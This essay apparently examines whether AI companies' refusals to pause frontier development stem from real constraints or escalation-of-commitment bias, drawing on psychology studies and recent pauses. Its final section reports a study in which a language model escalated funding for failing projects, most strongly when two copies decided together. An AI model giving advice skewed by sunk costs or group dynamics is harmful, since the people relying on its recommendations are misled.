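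Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards safety, which is a poor exchange if the safety practices at the top are still inadequate. He also points to a footnote where Amodei concedes that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could fall somewhat behind during a pause without losing all its influence, which weakens the case for keeping up.

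A calculation shows where bias could enter. One of the readers who discussed the delay on LessWrong suggested that AI might have about an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic built it quickly, and only 60 per cent if a competitor did. Suppose also that a pause joined by everyone would raise the chance to 95 per cent, and that if Anthropic stopped alone, the others would follow with probability *q*. If continuing guaranteed that Anthropic would get there first, stopping would be better only when

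0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) > 0.80,

or when *q* is above about 57 per cent. But continuing guarantees no such thing. With an even chance of finishing first, Anthropic's expected success from carrying on is 70 per cent, and the threshold falls to about 29 per cent. If competitors are nearly as careful, with a 75 per cent chance of success, it falls to 12.5 per cent.

The argument for continuing therefore depends on how much safer Anthropic thinks it is than other developers. Lawfare observed that each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so decide to keep going. They cannot all be right, and although Anthropic may have better grounds for the belief than most, its staff and shareholders also have a strong incentive to hold it.

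Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the training delay. Other news may have moved the price, and shareholders may have judged the delay too small to matter. Still, the rise is at least a reason to doubt that investors would abandon a company as soon as it slowed down.

### Pacing as de-escalation

De-escalation includes reducing a commitment as well as abandoning it, so pacing could qualify. But AI companies' commitment is still growing, only more slowly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when AI above a given level of capability arrives. By that definition, Anthropic's two measures amount to a delay of a few weeks at most. OpenAI's September pause was a real withdrawal, but it was brief, and the company returned to the same course with better security.

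Small reductions can still lead to larger ones. California officials cancelled their child support system only after an independent firm examined it and a committee pressured them, and AI companies are now letting in outside evaluators and asking for legislation. The fifth of Amodei's proposed principles would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. This closely resembles the rule Anthropic dropped for itself in February, except that it would apply to every company. One would expect this proposal from a company that gave up the old rule only because its competitors did not share it.

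Anthropic found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under the new rule, a government agency would have to decide this while a company with billions at stake argued that its model had not. Lifland expects such disputes to be unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would be easier to measure.

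In its June text, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. OpenAI's second pause had a clear trigger, the failure of its safety case, and a stated condition for ending. Anthropic's training delay has only a general condition for ending, that security and alignment must be good enough by January. Each company decides for itself whether it has met its condition. Embedded evaluators could tell the public if they disagreed, but neither company has given them the power to keep a pause in force.

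## Evidence that would tell path dependence from escalation bias

Amodei would lose a great deal if Anthropic stopped training models, but he could still be right to oppose a pause, because whether a pause would do harm does not depend on his motives. LILCO's managers also had strong motives for saying that closing Shoreham would ruin the company, and without compensation it might well have.

Any test for bias should also apply to supporters of a pause, because they have commitments too. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for limits on AI since 2023, and some researchers have staked their careers on the view that superintelligence would be a catastrophe. If AI development went well for another ten years, they would have reasons to explain the evidence away.

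Motive matters when outsiders cannot check a judgement. Anyone can use published benchmarks to repeat a calculation of how soon a Chinese company would catch up, so it makes little difference who did it first. But if a company says its confidential results show that it can make the next model safe, outsiders have to decide how far to trust it. If the company would say this whether or not it was true, its statement is not evidence, and outsiders should go back to what they believed before rather than conclude the opposite.

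### Signs of a constraint and signs of bias

A person can face a real constraint and be biased as well. The practical question is whether they would change their mind if the constraint went away. Someone who is describing a real constraint would do so, while someone who is rationalising a commitment would look for another reason to continue. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Question | If a real constraint explains the claim | If bias explains the claim |
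|---|---|---|
| Do newcomers and people without a stake agree? | Usually, once they know the facts | Less often than the people who began the project |
| Did the claimant fix conditions for stopping in advance, and keep them? | Yes, or changed them because of new evidence | No, or loosened them when they were about to apply |
| What happens when a stated reason fails? | Confidence falls | Confidence stays the same and another reason appears |
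| What happens when stopping gets cheaper? | The claim weakens | The claim stays the same |
| Does the claimant work on making a later stop safer? | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Are the claimed costs specific enough to check? | Usually | Often not |

### Newcomers and outsiders

The study of California banks compared loan decisions before and after managers were replaced. A loan's prospects do not depend on who approved it, so if a new manager judges the same loan differently, the bank's earlier view depended partly on the old manager. Similarly, if a new chief executive of an AI company decided that a pause was safe when the evidence had not changed, that would suggest the predecessor had been biased.

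A successor's agreement with the predecessor is harder to interpret. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2008) reports two experiments in which some participants chose a course of action and others inherited one. Those who had chosen it liked it more, and once the analysis controlled for this preference, responsibility had no further effect. People who had inherited a course of action but preferred it anyway persisted about as much as those who had chosen it. A board that wants to keep building AI will probably appoint someone who shares that preference, so the appointee's agreement is weak evidence of path dependence.

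The averages in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* fit the explanation that people simply like their own choices. Participants who had made the first choice gave a failing division $8.4 million, while the others gave it $7.0 million. When the division had done well, the gap was larger, at $11.5 million against $9.0 million. Self-justification should matter most after a failure, whereas people who like their own choice would favour it in both cases.

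Newcomers may also identify with the person they replace. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, gave 55 students a failing division that somebody else had chosen. Students who tried to imagine that person's thoughts and feelings put more money into it than those who tried to be objective (*d* = 0.58). In another experiment, 33 economics students took over a stranger's failing investment, and invested more if they had just written about working with other people rather than alone. The samples were small, and the *p*-value was 0.04 in two of the three experiments, so the true effect may be much weaker. Gunia and colleagues give the example of President Lyndon Johnson, who inherited 16,000 troops in Vietnam from his fellow Democrat John Kennedy and eventually raised the number to 537,000.

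People who had no say in the first decision can still be biased. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports an experiment that varied whether managers were involved in launching a product and how promising the product had looked. Managers escalated even when they had not been involved. The main cause was early optimism, which distorted how they interpreted later bad news. A commentator who has expected great things from AI for years could make this mistake without owning shares in an AI company, and someone who has always expected disaster could make the opposite mistake.

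A newcomer may disagree only because they know less. An outsider asked about a pause should therefore see the same evidence as the people in charge before giving an opinion.

This test can hardly be applied to AI companies yet, because Anthropic and OpenAI still have the chief executives who led them in early 2023. OpenAI's board removed Altman that November and appointed Emmett Shear, who had publicly favoured slowing AI down, but Altman returned within days. Former employees are another source of opinion. In a September 2026 report, *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*, CBS News interviewed Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who warns that AI could threaten humanity. But people often leave a company because they disagree with it, so former employees, like current ones, are not a random sample.

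Among outsiders with no obvious financial stake, wolajacy opposes a pause, while Lifland's group at the AI Futures Project wants one. Financial interest therefore cannot be the only reason people say it is too late to pause, but not everyone who knows the facts reaches that conclusion.

### Conditions fixed in advance

Construction firms that mothballed blocks of flats after 2008 decided in advance what price would make them start building again. Anyone who knew the price could check whether they kept to it. A condition for stopping works the same way, because a company sets it before it has a failure to defend. If the company later ignores the condition, outsiders at least know what it once considered reasonable.

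It matters who writes the condition. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested five ways of helping senior executives to drop a failing product. Committing at launch to a rule of their own did little to reduce the executives' bias. A rule set for them in advance worked better. Managers who write their own rule can make it lenient, or later remember exceptions they had in mind.

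A company that breaks its rule may be biased, or the rule may have been a bad one. Keeping a rule may be little evidence against bias if the company made it so weak that it never applied. Anthropic wrote its own promise to pause and withdrew it before having to pause under it, which is consistent with escalation bias. But an unbiased company would also have struggled with the promise's ambiguous thresholds.

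OpenAI did better in September 2026, when it stopped training after an assumption in its safety case failed, though keeping to that condition delayed it by less than two weeks. Supporters of a pause have also set conditions. The prohibition proposed in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would end once there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus on safety. It would be easier to hold supporters to those conditions if they said how much public support would be enough and which scientists would count toward the consensus.

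### How much a change of reasons proves

When Amodei called for slower development in September, Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, asked whether he was changing his doctrine. One would hope that an unbiased person would change doctrine after new evidence. A conclusion that stays the same while the reasons for it keep changing is more suspicious. Camerer and Weber looked for something similar in basketball. They controlled for each good reason to play an early draft pick and found that draft order still affected playing time.

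Biyalogorsky and colleagues suggest a subtler version, in which a manager accepts that a product's market share has fallen but then decides that market share matters less than they had thought. The fall itself is no reason to think so. Someone would be doing the same thing if they thought a four-month American lead over China was decisive, then dismissed the lead as irrelevant once it grew to nine months.

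People usually have several reasons for a conclusion and give only the best one in public. If that reason fails, they may turn to another that they believed all along. Amodei says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were weak. By his own account that reason no longer holds, and he still rejects a pause on other grounds. But he has also moved towards slowing down, so losing the reason may well have affected his view. He gave this explanation in 2026, and a statement from 2023 would be better evidence of what he thought then.

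An observer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a change of reasons should shift their opinion. They start with some odds that the claim comes from bias rather than a real constraint, and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the change if bias explains the claim, divided by the probability of seeing it if a real constraint does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer considers the two explanations equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. A company then gives a new reason for saying that it is too late to stop. Biased companies do this 60 per cent of the time, but companies facing a real constraint do it 40 per cent of the time, because circumstances change and people think of better arguments. The odds of bias become

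1 × 0.60/0.40 = 1.5,

which is a probability of 60 per cent. A change of reasons that no new evidence can explain would be more telling. If biased companies make such a change 30 per cent of the time and others 10 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 3.

| Probability of bias beforehand | After an ordinary change of reasons | After a change without new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 43% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% |
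| 80% | 86% | 92% |

In every row, the result still depends heavily on the observer's starting opinion. An observer who began at even odds would need eight independent signs as strong as an ordinary change of reasons, or three as strong as a change without new evidence, to reach a 95 per cent probability of bias. Real signs are seldom independent. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and gave new reasons for continuing in the same announcement, so counting these as two signs would overstate the evidence of bias. Even a 95 per cent probability of bias would not show that a pause was safe.

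Persistence alone may reveal almost nothing. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, gave 123 employees of an international engineering firm a scenario based on its business. In the scenario, they had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget trying to win a customer who would probably choose a competitor. They could stop, or risk the remaining $40,000 on a 20 per cent chance of recovering the full $100,000. Stopping was better, because it would lose $60,000, while continuing had an expected loss of $80,000.

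Of the 60 employees who imagined that they had authorised the spending themselves, 30 continued, as did 26 of the 58 who imagined that a predecessor had authorised it. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. An observer who started with even odds and learned only that a manager had continued could put the probability that the manager had made the first decision at 53 per cent.

### When stopping gets easier

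The most direct test of whether a constraint is real is to relax it. Guenzel's takeover study used chance movements in share prices that changed what a company had paid for a business without changing what the business was worth. For AI, the ideal event would make stopping less dangerous from then on and change nothing else. LILCO's exit from Shoreham comes fairly close to this ideal, and suggests that the threat to the company's survival had been a real constraint.

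It can be reasonable to maintain a claim after costs fall if the fall is too small or another cost has risen. It also matters whose costs have fallen. LILCO's response shows that the company cared about its own survival, but not whether closing the plant was good for Long Island.

Two events in late November should have weakened some "too late" arguments. Ahmed reported that Chinese models might fall nine months behind, which would give the United States more time for a pause. Anthropic's shares then rose on the day it announced a training delay, which should reassure people who think investors would abandon any company that slowed down. Early December was too soon for a fair test, but a check next spring could show whether the people who rely most on fears about China or investors have become any less confident.

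### Preparing for a later stop

Someone who thinks stopping would be right if only it were safer has a reason to make it safer. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, compared the present situation to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake, as Quartz (2026) reported in June. (OpenAI's pauses show that a company does have a brake for its own training, so the remark makes more sense for the industry as a whole.)

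In its June text, Anthropic at least promised to help develop a way to pause AI. Sloan (2026), in *The architecture of a pause*, thought this was probably the company's clearest statement of the kind. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic also planned to bring together officials, scientists, civil society groups and competitors to discuss how a pause could work.

Spending would be better evidence than promises, which are easy to make. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power in the third quarter of 2026. A hypothetical $100 million spent on ways to verify a pause would have been about 1 per cent of that. The comparison would be unfair to someone like wolajacy, who has no such budget. But a person who fears that investors would not return after a pause could still support a government guarantee to encourage them to return.

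### Costs that someone can check

When a bank sets aside money for a bad loan, it predicts the loss in dollars, and the prediction can later be compared with the actual loss. Many claims about the harm of a pause are much vaguer. wolajacy does not say how long the AI winter would last, and Brose does not say how large a lead has to be before it becomes impossible to recover.

Capital Economics' estimate that a retreat from AI investment would take about 0.3 percentage points off American growth is easier to check. Amodei's forecast is also fairly specific, but it is about the danger of continuing. He thinks a swarm of rogue AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months of his September essay. If no such attack has happened by the end of September 2027, people could still dispute whether he was wrong, because he said only that it could happen.

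An honest person may be vague because they have no good basis for a number, so vagueness doesn't prove bias. A precise number can also mislead, as Sacks's 75 per cent figure for AI's share of American growth did. The larger problem is that nobody can check a forecast about a pause that never happens.

Short pauses can provide some evidence. Anthropic's six-week training delay should end in January 2027. Supporters and opponents could publish forecasts now of how many staff and customers the company will lose by then, and how far its competitors will catch up. Comparing the forecasts with the results would show whose claims about a short pause were exaggerated, though it would not settle what a year's pause would do.

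### Records that would help

An anonymous survey of staff at the leading companies would probably help most. Staff could report how long they have worked there, how much their shares are worth and what they think a pause would do. If those with more to lose gave larger estimates of the harm, that would fit bias, but it could also be because senior staff own more shares and know more. A better comparison would be between people hired for similar jobs just before and just after a sharp rise in the share price. They should know about the same amount but have very different stakes, like the basketball players on either side of a contract threshold.

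Companies could also keep dated estimates of the harm a pause would do, with a probability for each reason they expect harm, and deposit them with an outside body before major events. For example, an estimate made before Chinese models were thought to have fallen further behind could be compared with one made a month later. Board minutes would show whether directors had discussed conditions for stopping before those conditions were needed. These records would be commercially sensitive, but an auditor could read them and publish only whether the estimates had changed with the evidence.

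A third useful source of evidence would be a panel of experts who have no money in AI and have never campaigned for or against a pause. Half could read a company's argument with the company's name on it, and half could read the same argument without the name. All of them should have access to the technical evidence, since otherwise they might disagree with the company only because they lacked information.

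### What reduces escalation

The evidence is mixed on the standard advice to replace the people in charge. In the experiments by Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, bringing in a new decision maker reduced commitment to a failing product slightly more than a rule set in advance did, but neither removed the bias completely.

Dunegan and colleagues found that the effect of a new decision maker depended on how the firm treated the first decision. Half of the employees heard that the decision showed good judgement despite the result, and half heard that it showed poor judgement. The table shows how many continued.

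| | Good judgement | Poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Employee made the first decision | 21 of 31 | 9 of 29 |
| Predecessor made the first decision | 11 of 28 | 15 of 30 |

Staw and Ross had expected reassurance to make withdrawing easier for managers. Instead, among employees who had made the first decision, those who heard reassurance saw less risk in spending more, and over two thirds of them continued. Dunegan and colleagues concluded that a firm should keep its original managers and present disappointing results to them in negative terms. That seems risky as general advice because managers who expect blame may hide bad news, which would not show up in a scenario where everyone already knows the results.

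Another approach is to change how people think about the first decision. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented projects as real options, in which the first investment buys the right to continue later if things go well. Decision makers who had seen the project this way treated bad news as worse and more important, and escalated less than newcomers did. An AI company could approve a training run in a similar way, by naming in advance the safety result it would need before paying for the next stage.

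In *Deescalation strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several techniques and found that people escalated less when they expected to explain how they had reached their decision, but not when they expected others to judge them by the outcome. But in 2021, Schulz-Hardt and others could not reproduce these effects with closely matched materials, and a second attempt with stronger instructions and more participants also failed.

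Accountability may take time to work. *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, by Moser, Wolff and Soucek, describes an experiment in which students mentored a fictional trainee through up to eight rounds of mostly bad reports. After each round, they could keep, dismiss or transfer him. Students who expected to explain their decision process to a committee of experts were readier to give up on him, mainly in the later rounds. They also searched for information more fairly, but this effect faded, and the time they spent gathering information deepened their commitment. An AI company that keeps training models while it studies whether to stop could have the same problem.

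There is less direct evidence that outside evaluators help. California's independent firm helped end the child support project, but only after ten months and with pressure from a state committee. An evaluator who can only advise also lacks a new decision maker's power to stop the project. Gunia and colleagues recommend true outsiders, which is a reason to be wary of evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years. Outside evaluators would probably be more useful if they helped set the stopping conditions before the results came in, and if someone other than the company decided whether it had met them.

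### Advice from language models

Companies may also ask AI models whether to continue. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, in 6,500 trials based on Staw's experiment. Acting alone, the model gave a failing division $4.65 million of the $20 million when it had made the initial funding decision itself, and $5.18 million when it had not. It gave successful divisions about $14 million. As an adviser, it never supported an executive's plan to put more money into a failing division.

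The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. The copies escalated in 46 per cent of trials when one had the final say, and in 99 per cent when they decided as equals. These figures need checking. The paper gives the average share of money for one division as 46 and 99 per cent in the two groups but only 49 per cent overall, and with groups of nearly equal size the overall average should be about 73 per cent.

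In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's university fees to pay, and held stock options tied to the division. The model gave the division 69 per cent of a $50 million budget on average. The model may have been accurately portraying a self-interested man, so the result is weaker evidence that the model itself misjudged the investment.

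Newer models may behave differently, but a company can test the one it uses. It could describe the decision about a pause to the model twice, with the same future costs and benefits, but include the money already spent and the names of the people who spent it in only one version. If the model recommends continuing only in that version, the company should not rely on its advice.
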